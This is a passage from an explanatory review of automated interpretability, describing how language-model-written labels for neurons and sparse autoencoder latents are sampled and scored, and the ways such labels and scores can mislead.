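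Researchers can refute the claim that the network computes with a feature only by changing the feature and observing the output. Šekrst and Geld describe such a test from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer would probably not have changed in that way if the label had been wrong. The features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, but the researchers observed the effect in Claude itself.

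Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 XL. The model processes "The year after 2023 is", but with one neuron's value replaced by its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, but not those involving numbers, replacing the neurons that GPT-4's labels tied most confidently to a concept had about as much effect as replacing random ones. Neurons chosen directly by their activations on the relevant words had much larger effects, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels were a poor guide to them. No single neuron was enough to change the answer on any task.

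That result concerns neurons in an old model, and a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because the neuron might matter in a task nobody tried. Still, the result shows that a feature can be active on a concept without the network relying on that feature to use the concept.

A latent's label can also score poorly even though the latent's effect on the output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection, so an ordinary pipeline would rank it as poorly understood. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) treats describing how input leads to activation and describing how activation leads to output as separate problems, with the second needing its own evaluation methods.

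Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring for labels that describe a feature's effect on output. The subject model generates text with and without a change to the feature, and the score is how much more probable a scorer finds the label after reading the changed text. A strong enough change can force the same output every time and make almost any direction look interpretable. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only changes that shift the model's predictions by the same amount. At matched strength, latents from trained autoencoders scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one.

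## How the choice of examples produces plausible but wrong labels

Some wrong labels result from researchers' choice of which passages the explainer reads. The explainer sees only a short list of passages from one collection of text, usually those where the feature is strongest. Van der Ben and colleagues gave it at most ten passages of 32 tokens each. In their prompt, they asked for one or two sentences and told the explainer to "focus on the common pattern across all examples". Paulo and colleagues, in their prompt, allowed the explainer to leave uninformative examples out of the description.

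A language model asked to label a feature from a set of passages nearly always proposes one tidy pattern, which usually fits those passages. Whether the pattern also fits the rest of the feature's activity depends on how the researchers chose the passages.

### Labels from the top of the range

Suppose a feature is active on any mention of heat, most strongly on weather reports about heatwaves and more weakly on hot soup, fevers and overheated engines. If the explainer is given only the 20 passages with the strongest activation, all of them are weather reports, and it labels the feature "weather reports about extreme heat".

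A label such as "weather reports" can be tested on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. If weather reports fill only the top two tenths, a careful scorer accepts 20 of the active passages and rejects all the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.6. If the active test passages all come from the top two tenths, the same label scores 1.0.

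Showing the explainer passages from the whole range should help, but it can also produce a vague label. The list now mixes soup, fevers, engines and weather, so the explainer may miss what they share and answer "descriptions of physical conditions". That label covers all 100 active passages, but if it also covers 40 of the 100 inactive ones, it scores (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. This is higher than the narrow label's score, even though a reader learns little about the feature from it.

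Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples on more than 500 latents. They gave the explainer only the passages with the strongest activations, a random sample of all active passages, or an equal share from each tenth of the activation range. Labels from the strongest passages were concise and specific, and were the best at ruling out inactive text. But they missed more of the active text, and the weaker the activation, the more they missed. On average they scored lower on detection and fuzzing than labels from the two broader samples, which scored about the same. Labels from the broader samples also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller.

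The broader samples sometimes produced labels that were too vague to mean much, as in the heat example. Some published labels from the same pipeline are also this vague. The label for one early-layer latent begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". The label scored 0.68 and 0.56 on the pipeline's two tests, where 0.5 is chance. It is hard to know whether the sampling made the label vague or the latent has no simpler description.

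Paulo and colleagues found the weakness of labels written only from the passages that activate a feature most strongly because they tested the labels across the whole range of activation. They point out that a test on the strongest passages alone would have hidden the weakness, and that pipelines commonly use only those passages both to write and to test labels. The label for Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fits the strongest passages but not the median one, would easily pass such a test.

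Rarely active latents provide few examples, even when sampled broadly. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the latents were active fewer than 200 times in ten million tokens, compared with about 10% in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger autoencoder learned more latents specific to particular datasets. A label for such a latent depends heavily on which text the researchers ran through the model.

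### One neuron, three meanings

Concern about the choice of text predates automated labelling. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can seem to have a different clear meaning in each collection of text. In that study, people rather than language models read the text.

The experiment in "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences and a sample of online novels. For each sentence, the researchers took the 768-number summary vector from BERT's last layer and treated each position in it as a neuron.

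Neuron 221 activated most strongly on Quora questions about the meaning of songs, such as one about Eric Clapton's "Angel". Anyone who saw only those questions would label it a neuron for song titles. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and reported events, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

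To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether a set held the ten that activated a neuron most strongly or ten random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen by activation and in only 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern in one source rarely carried over to the others, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

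Random directions in the same space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets. So a pattern shared by the passages that most strongly activate a feature is weak evidence that the feature is a meaningful unit.

The first of Bolukbasi and colleagues' three explanations is that each source covers only a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which source a sentence came from, so the sentences that most strongly activate any direction come from a different region of the space in each source. In most comparisons between two sources, the activation range of a neuron's ten strongest sentences in one did not overlap with the range in the other. A label from the source with weaker activations therefore describes the middle of the neuron's range, even though its examples are "top-activating" within that source.

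The second explanation, which accounts for the patterns themselves, is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances were more alike for directions where annotators had found a pattern. The annotators may have been describing a cluster of sentences that happened to lie at the far end of the direction, while the direction itself meant something else or nothing.

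The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

Unusual sentences made up a large share of the lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed them.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within any one source, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four sources, far more often than expected by chance. A list of top sentences is a poor way to find these directions, because each sentence contains several concepts and those shared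 across the list may not include the one that matters.

The study used one vector per sentence from the last layer of a single model, whereas sparse autoencoders work on individual tokens. Its numbers therefore do not transfer directly to them, but its advice to test an interpretation on several datasets does. Using a mixed collection of text may also help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results probably escape the illusion, partly because its top examples came from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and each set of examples drew on at least two of them. But the paper concedes that if a neuron is strongest in only one kind of text, the top examples could still all come from one part of the collection.

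### Wrong labels on sparse autoencoder latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came across wrong labels while testing whether latents make good classifiers. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text concerns Italy or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they found the latent in a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder that best separated the yes cases from the no cases, then had GPT-4o label it. The tasks gave them information about each latent that did not depend on the label.

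Latent 50817 separated the Italian cases from the rest almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989. Its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

This could happen if the passages that activated the latent most strongly were lists of authors with Italian surnames, and the explainer's label covered the authors but not the nationality. Kantamneni and colleagues class the label as incorrect, but the classification result shows only that the latent responds to Italian things when no researchers are involved. The latent might also respond to researchers, in which case the label describes part of its activity and misses the rest. Either way, someone searching a catalogue for a latent about Italy would not find it.

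A subtler case is a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms", which detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an area under the curve of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the area fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. They then tried the phrase in 15 languages, and the latent was most active on the English and not active at all on the French. The label fits the English text, but it describes a meaning, while the latent responds to something closer to an English phrase. An explainer given only English examples could not have distinguished the two.

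In the same study, one latent was fairly good at telling ChatGPT text from human text, with an area under the curve of 0.82, but it was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A researcher who judged the latent by this dataset alone might have wrongly labelled it a detector of AI writing.

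These are selected cases. Kantamneni and colleagues picked out interesting latents and did not measure how often labels go wrong.

### Repeating the test with different examples

If a label depends on the examples, its score may depend on them too. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much. They scored latents in two subject models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and varied four parts of the pipeline one at a time:

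- the collection of text: the Pile, on which the autoencoders were trained, a second set of general web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub
- the random draw of examples: five separate draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording of the label: the original and three paraphrases

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The first two changes affect both the passages behind the label and the passages that test it.

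Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, the same one that showed fuzzing to be unstable when labels were reworded:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the pipeline changes. If one feature scores 0.8 on every draw and another always scores 0.3, the correlation is 1. If both jump between 0.3 and 0.8 from draw to draw, it is close to 0. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when features differ less than expected from noise alone. Values below 0.5 again count as poor, and values above 0.75 count as good.

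| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Rewording a label does at most moderate damage to every score except fuzzing. Switching the explainer does more damage. Detection holds up, but simulation falls below 0.5 on Apertus, and fuzzing and purity fall below 0.5 on both models. Changing the text or the draw makes every score unreliable.

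The labels often barely changed. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages, and that the similarity of two labels can't be used to predict whether their scores will be similar.

In other cases the labels changed completely while the scores stayed high, much as with BERT's neuron 221. The explainer labelled one Apertus latent as headings and titles on the Pile (simulation score 0.68), physical properties of objects on C4 (0.77), attributed statements on Wikipedia (0.82), and assembly code on GitHub (0.82). A researcher using any one of these collections would have had a reasonable-looking label with a good score. Detection scores were lower, at 0.60 to 0.65.

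The intraclass correlation can make scores look worse than they are, because it also falls when features hardly differ. Detection scores on Pythia, for example, have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 between features. Each test had ten active and ten inactive passages, so a single changed answer moves the score by 0.05. A low correlation here mostly means the test was too short to distinguish the features. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per latent, which should give steadier scores.

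The average simulation score also varied between draws in a way that looks like a fault in the pipeline. It ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, and the five draws came in the same order on both models. Each draw had about 240 features, so chance differences in the passages each feature got should mostly cancel out. Something common to all the features seems to have changed between draws, possibly because the pipeline reused its random seeds, so that each draw took the same positions from every feature's list. A shift that affects all features equally would lower the intraclass correlation without changing which features score best.

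The ranking of the features also changed. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under different conditions and measured how much they overlapped relative to random picks. On Pythia, when only the wording of the label changed, the overlap was 28 times the chance level for simulation and 43 times for detection. Between draws of examples, it was 0.8 times for simulation and 2.1 times for detection, and on Apertus it was about equal to chance for both. Someone picking the ten best-explained features for closer study would therefore get an almost entirely different ten from another draw.

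The same instability affects comparisons between autoencoder designs. Van der Ben and colleagues tested three designs with the rest of the pipeline fixed, then divided the variation in scores among everything they had changed. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% of the variation to the draw in the paper's text but 50% in its table, where they also attribute 38% to the collection of text and 2% to the design. The design's share was 3% or less nearly everywhere except detection on Apertus, where it was 11% in the paper's text and 15% in its table, still well below the share for the collection of text. No design did consistently better across the four scores. The largest gap on Pythia was between two designs on simulation, and it vanished on fuzzing.

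These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. For instance, including computer code among the collections of text makes the choice of text look like a larger factor. Van der Ben and colleagues treat the estimates as approximate because they did not test every combination, and they do not claim that the result holds for other scorers, layers or designs. Their narrower and better supported conclusion is that a difference between two designs can't reliably be credited to the designs when it is measured on one collection of text with one draw.

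A feature may be specific to one kind of text, in which case a low correlation across collections would reflect it accurately. A latent for legal phrasing, for example, should score differently on contracts and on code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this for distant collections, but they argue that specialization can't explain all of the unreliability, because scores were also unreliable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The overlap figure they cite for that pair, 0.68, matches the one their table gives for all four collections on Pythia, so it isn't clear how unreliable the scores are between the Pile and C4 alone. The five random draws are stronger evidence, because they all came from the same collection and a feature can't be specific to one draw.

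Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat the scoring on several draws before comparing anything, and report the text, how they chose examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They present this as a test of reliability and make no claim about validity, meaning whether the scores measure how interpretable a feature is. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If researchers always tested on the same heatwave reports, the label "weather reports about extreme heat" would get the same high score every time and would still be wrong about soup, fevers and engines.

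## Single-concept labels for features that respond to several things

Even a representative set of passages doesn't guarantee a correct label. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, as in Zhang and Wang's imagined example, and the explainer receives passages about both. Most pipelines still prompt it for one short description of what all the passages have in common. The explainer can name only Socrates or give a description loose enough to cover both, such as "famous people and places", and either wrong label can score well.

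### Why the explainer settles on one theme

The instructions encourage labels with a single idea. Zhang and Wang limited the label to one sentence of at most 15 words. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, wanted to find several meanings per feature, but they still told the explainer to look for "overarching concepts" and not to list the marked words. Under such instructions, a label like "Socrates; also Los Angeles" looks like a failure to find the pattern.

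The examples also encourage single-concept labels. The passages that activate a feature most strongly often share one meaning, as the heatwave reports did, and when they don't, one meaning usually has a majority. If 14 of 20 passages mention Socrates, the other six look like noise. Letting the explainer skip uninformative examples, as Paulo and colleagues did, helps when a feature has one meaning but hurts when it has several.

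Some methods also allow only one concept per label because of how they calculate it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, label parts of image-recognition networks. They take the roughly 30 images that most strongly activate a neuron, convert each into a vector with a model trained on images and text, and average the vectors to suppress irrelevant background. The neuron gets whichever label from a preset list lies closest to the average. If 20 of the images show snow and ten show dogs, the average probably lies nearest to snow, so the label omits dogs. The method includes a separate measure of polysemanticity, but the label still names only one concept.

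### Alternatives, conditions and strengths

A feature can respond to several things in different ways, and each calls for a different sort of label.

For a polysemantic feature, which is active on A or on B, the accurate label is a list.

A compositional feature is active only when conditions combine, as in "A and B" or "A and not B". *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes one in Gemma 2. An explainer that read the passages where the feature was most active labelled it "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Further tests pointed to informal French phrasing in discussions of technical problems. One sentence can describe such a feature if it includes every condition, but the original label left out the French.

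Other features respond to different concepts at different activation strengths. Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, responds to snow and skiing when its activation is high and to dogs when it is lower. An accurate label has to match each concept to a range of activation.

These categories overlap, since neuron 136 is also polysemantic, but they lead to different scoring errors. A label that omits an alternative doesn't cover some passages where the feature is active, while one that omits a condition covers some where it is inactive.

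### A label that covers 60% of the activity

Suppose 60% of a feature's active passages mention Socrates and 40% mention Los Angeles, and the label is "mentions of Socrates". If the passages that activate the feature most strongly are all about Socrates, and the test mixes only those with random text, a careful scorer gets every answer right. The label then gets a perfect score even though it misses the Los Angeles passages.

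Now take 100 active passages from the whole range and 100 inactive ones. The scorer accepts the 60 Socrates passages, rejects the 40 Los Angeles ones and rejects all the inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.80. For the correlation, write 1 for an active passage and 0 for an inactive one. The recorded values then add up to 100, the predicted values to 60 and their products to 60, so

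$$\rho = \frac{60 - (60 \times 100)/200}{\sqrt{(60 - 60^2/200)(100 - 100^2/200)}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{42 \times 50}} \approx 0.65.$$

Both numbers look respectable for a label that misses two-fifths of the feature's activity.

If the strongest passages are all about Socrates, activity on Los Angeles must be weaker, and the correlation can be much higher. Suppose the feature's activation is 10 on Socrates and 3 on Los Angeles, and the scorer predicts 10 and 0. The correlation rises to 0.97, because missing a 3 lowers it only slightly when the other values are 10s and 0s. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.80. For this kind of error, the yes-or-no test is stricter than full simulation, even though it takes less compute, provided that it samples the weak activations.

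The umbrella label "famous people and places" is instead too broad. It covers all 100 active passages, but also any inactive passage that mentions Napoleon or Paris.

| Label | Active passages accepted, of 100 | Inactive passages wrongly accepted, of 100 | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
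| "Famous people and places", if they are rare in the inactive text | 100 | 5 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| The same label, if they are fairly common | 100 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The same label, if they are very common | 100 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The label "Socrates" misses 40% of the passages that activate the feature, so the umbrella label, famous people and places, scores higher unless it fits more than 40% of the inactive passages. Random text rarely mentions famous people and places that often, so an ordinary detection test favours the umbrella label. A reader who trusted that label would wrongly expect the feature to be active on Napoleon.

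If all 100 inactive passages were about other famous people and places, the umbrella label would fall to 0.5 and "Socrates" would stay at 0.80. So the choice of inactive passages determines which of the two wrong labels scores higher. "Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 1.0 with either set of passages, but a prompt that asks for a common pattern makes the explainer less likely to propose it.

### Missing conditions and feature absorption

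Leaving out an alternative costs a label 0.20 in this example. Leaving out a condition can cost almost nothing.

Suppose a feature is active on US cities except Chicago. Passages that mention a US city make up 1% of the corpus, and a tenth of those are about Chicago. A test with 100 random inactive passages will usually contain no mention of Chicago. The label "US cities" therefore averages about 0.9995 in balanced accuracy, even though the feature doesn't respond to one of the country's largest cities. Showing the explainer more active passages wouldn't help, because Chicago isn't in any of them.

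Training can produce exceptions like this one. Chanin and colleagues named the problem feature absorption. Zhang and Wang describe it as a general latent failing to activate on some specific cases while other latents take over its role. The sparsity penalty is a reason to expect it.

Suppose that on the word "Chicago" the subject model's activations contain a "US city" direction and a "Chicago" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each direction needs both to be active, and their values add up to 2. But the Chicago latent could point along the diagonal between the two directions. That latent alone, at a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, would reconstruct the same vector with a lower sparsity penalty. If the encoder's weights are separate from the decoder's, the encoder can learn to keep the city latent off on "Chicago".

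The exceptions are arbitrary because they depend on which cities happened to get their own latents, not on what "US city" means. Another training run might make Boston an exception. Anyone who used the city latent as a detector, trusting its label and near-perfect score, would unknowingly miss every passage about Chicago.

### One label for each cluster of passages

The most direct way to avoid missing an alternative label is to ask for more than one. Kopf and colleagues do this with a method called PRISM. For each feature, they collect 1,000 excerpts of web text, spread evenly across the top 1% of the feature's activations. A small model converts each excerpt into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the excerpts into five groups of similar text. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts in each group that activate the feature most strongly, with the most active tokens marked,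 and writes one label per group.

OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues give every feature five labels, however many meanings it has, and treat low similarity among the labels as a sign of polysemanticity. This can mislead because the clustering algorithm groups excerpts by the topic of the whole text, which need not match what activates the feature. A feature active on full stops could end up with clusters about cooking, law and sport. If Gemini labels each cluster by its marked full stops, the five labels will agree, but if it labels them by topic, a feature with one meaning will appear to have five. One of the researchers labelled six features by hand without seeing Gemini's labels, and the similarity scores closely matched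 that person's own ratings, but six features and one rater are too few to show how often the measure goes wrong.

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that include the labelled concept. They ran these and 1,000 random texts through the subject model and calculated the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. They tested about 60 features in each model. For comparison, they scored OpenAI's labels on GPT-2 XL and, on the other models, single labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose method also uses a feature's effect on the output.

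| Features | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label from the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Comparing the best of five labels with a single label favors the five, because more attempts give more chances to score well by luck. Kopf and colleagues measured this effect by giving GPT-2 XL's neurons labels that belonged to other neurons. The best of five still averaged 0.65, about what OpenAI's single labels scored. The fair baseline for PRISM's 0.85 is therefore 0.65, and luck doesn't explain the gain on GPT-2 XL. The gain shows that one of the five labels usually fits, but the other four could be wrong without lowering the score, and the average PRISM label is no better than OpenAI's.

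PRISM shows no clear gain for sparse autoencoder latents, which may be partly due to the scoring. Kopf and colleagues average a feature's activation over texts of up to 512 tokens, which works better for neurons that are active on many tokens than for latents that are active on one or two.

PRISM scores a label using recorded activations, not a model's opinion of the label. But Gemini writes both the label and the texts that represent it in the test. If Gemini interprets one of its own vague labels too narrowly, the test covers only that narrow interpretation.

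### Weighted concepts and activation ranges

A list of labels gives no information about which meaning goes with strong activity and which with weak. Oikarinen and Weng addressed this in 2024 with what they call linear explanations, which they tested on image-recognition networks. Their explanation of a neuron is a weighted sum of concepts, for example

$$s(x) = w_1\,P(\text{snow} \mid x) + w_2\,P(\text{dog} \mid x),$$

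where $P(\text{snow} \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows snow. The probabilities come from human annotations or from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A regression then picks up to ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the neuron's activation on all the images, including those with weak activation.

They used all the images because the ones that activate a neuron most strongly account for little of its effect. When they set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's answers changed, the top 100 images accounted for only about 1.5% of the neuron's total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. A label that fits the top 100 images perfectly can therefore describe very little of what the neuron does.

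On new images, the weighted sums that used SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with ResNet-50's real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best single-concept method. This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng also ran ablation scoring, which replaces the real activations with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, the weighted sums scored 0.07 and the earlier methods 0.02 or less. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

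A weighted sum works well for "snow or dogs" but poorly for conditions such as "US city and not Chicago". A negative weight on Chicago can cancel the positive weight on US cities, but it also makes the prediction negative for passages about the band Chicago.

Logical formulas handle conditions properly. In 2020 Mu and Andreas searched for combinations such as "cat OR dog" that matched where a neuron was active. Oikarinen and Weng object that a formula treats the neuron as either on or off, and that the search is slow. In 2023 Rosa and colleagues extended the method by dividing each neuron's activations into five bands and finding a formula for each. This accounted for activation strength, but readers then had to interpret about 15 interacting concepts per neuron.

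Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025) applied the idea of bands to language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. They used text already labeled by category, such as news articles sorted into world, sports, business and science. They counted any entry in a layer's output vector as a neuron. For each neuron and category, they calculated the average activation $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then assigned the category the range from $\mu - \tau\sigma$ to $\mu + \tau\sigma$, where $\tau$ sets the width.

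One Llama neuron responded mostly to science and technology news. Articles near the middle of its technology range were about computer chips. Those near the top had more to do with business, such as subscription pricing for Wi-Fi, and some near the bottom had elements of sports or world news.

To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make the models worse at recognising one category without harming the others. They compared switching off the important neurons completely with switching them off only when their activation fell inside the target category's range. The second method did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other categories (14 on Llama). This result depends on the models' behaviour and human category labels, not on a language model's grading.

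However, the method can only find meanings that are already in the list of categories. The ranges also overlap heavily in early layers and in less important neurons, where a given activation could belong to any of several categories. The neurons' activations form a bell curve around an average, which makes a range easy to define. But sparse autoencoder latents are zero on nearly every token, so it isn't clear that the approach would carry over to them.

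### Agents that keep rival labels

The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* keeps several candidate labels for a feature, ranks them on seven measures and averages the ranks. Two measures, a t-test and an effect size, use only the recorded activations to compare passages that should activate the feature with passages that shouldn't. The other five also need a language model or a text-embedding model, and one is a model's rating of the label from 0 to 10. A judge model decides whether two good labels differ in meaning, so flagging a feature as polysemantic depends on a model's judgement even when the activations support both labels.

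One of the flagged features is in layer 4 of a Gemma 2 model. Its top candidate label was "coding snippets and equations", with an average rank of 2.3, followed closely by "terms related to medical research and methodologies" at 2.6. A third candidate combined pharmacology and geometry. The feature may have unrelated meanings, or the agent may have missed something that equations and drug names share, such as unusual strings of characters.

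After up to four rounds of revision, a refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking included one original label and up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

The breakdown by round fits that explanation. With Claude, the original label won for 17% of features, and the labels from the four rounds won for 17%, 22%, 22% and 23%. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than the label from any single round. So the win rates are not evidence that revision improves labels. The French troubleshooting feature is better evidence, because all four refined labels mentioned French and ranked above the original, but it is a single case that the researchers chose to show.

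### The most active features get the worst labels

Most benchmarks average a score over features and give each one equal weight. Zhang and Wang, in their October 2026 study, argue that this hides a problem, because a few latents account for much of the activity. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ on token $x$, and average this over tokens. In autoencoders with thousands of latents, the ten that are active most often typically account for about 8% of all activation.

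Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) sorts an autoencoder's latents into four groups by dominance and scores 20 latents from each group. The explainer writes a label for each latent from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. In each question, the scorer sees three passages, with high, medium and low activation, and ranks them by activation using only the label. The score is the share of questions in which all three are in the right order. Random guessing would get one in six right.

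DAME therefore tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature activates, as well as whether it activates. On 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared each correct label with one that swapped high and middle activations. DAME ranked the correct label higher every time, but yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22 features, because both labels predict activity on the same passages.

Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap is small but consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and about two-thirds of the autoencoders show it. It is around five or six points for some designs and slightly reversed for two others.

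Zhang and Wang tested whether the gap arose because dominant latents need longer labels, raising the 15-word limit to 30 and then 60 words on 28 autoencoders. Accuracy across all latents rose from 57% to 60%, but the gap stayed between four and five points. The longer labels were still based on the same 20 strongest passages, so the extra words couldn't cover a meaning that appears only at lower strengths.

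The scorer in DAME is a language model, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge, so they also looked for the gap without one. They trained small autoencoders on artificial data with known underlying concepts. Dominant latents were again less likely to stay within a single concept. They then checked whether latents behaved more like "A and B" or "A or B". For the dominant quarter, the best-matching "or" had an average correlation of 0.62 with the latent, compared with 0.45 for the best single concept and 0.14 for the best "and". The other latents showed the same order with lower values. At least in artificial data, then, dominant latents tend to respond to any of several concepts, which a single-concept label hides.

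The evidence from larger models is weaker. In public autoencoders for three sizes of Qwen3, dominant latents scored worse in 42%, 50% and 42% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. For Gemma 2 9B, they scored worse in 75% of cases. Dominance measures a latent's share of activation, which may differ from its effect on the model's output.

Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions, which determine what each adds to the reconstruction, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the typical autoencoder, a latent in the most dominant quarter has 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

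Some near-duplicate latents are active on mostly different tokens. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a test text, they were active on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, with only seven in common. But adding either latent's direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "His ultimate" made the model more likely to continue with "aim". Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, in which an autoencoder divides one direction among several latents that are each active only in certain contexts.

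Sharding makes single-concept labels misleading in another way. The labels "definite articles" and "possessives" may both accurately describe when their latents are active, but a reader would reasonably take them for two separate things.

The frequency of sharding is harder to estimate. Zhang and Wang gave GPT-5.6 Sol the strongest passages for pairs of near-duplicates that were active in different places, without telling it how they had chosen the pairs. For 16% of the pairs, it twice judged that the two latents covered different parts of one broader category, such as "they" and "he or she" among pronouns. The rate was 3% for comparison pairs with dissimilar directions. For about half of the near-duplicates, it found too little evidence to judge.

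## Scores that can be earned without reading the label

The worked examples so far assumed that the scorer bases its answers on the label. But test passages can contain other clues to the right answer, such as the position of a mark, and a scorer that follows those clues will do well with any label, even a wrong one. To see how much the label contributes, researchers can score two substitutes on the same passages, a shuffled label that belongs to another feature and a simple rule that uses no label.

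### Shuffled labels and label-free rules

Shuffling the labels changes which label the scorer sees but keeps the passages and the scorer the same. If the score stays high, the scorer wasn't relying on the label. Paulo and colleagues ran this control on latents in Gemma 2 9B. The median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection with the right labels, and fell to 0.51 on both, about chance, with random labels.

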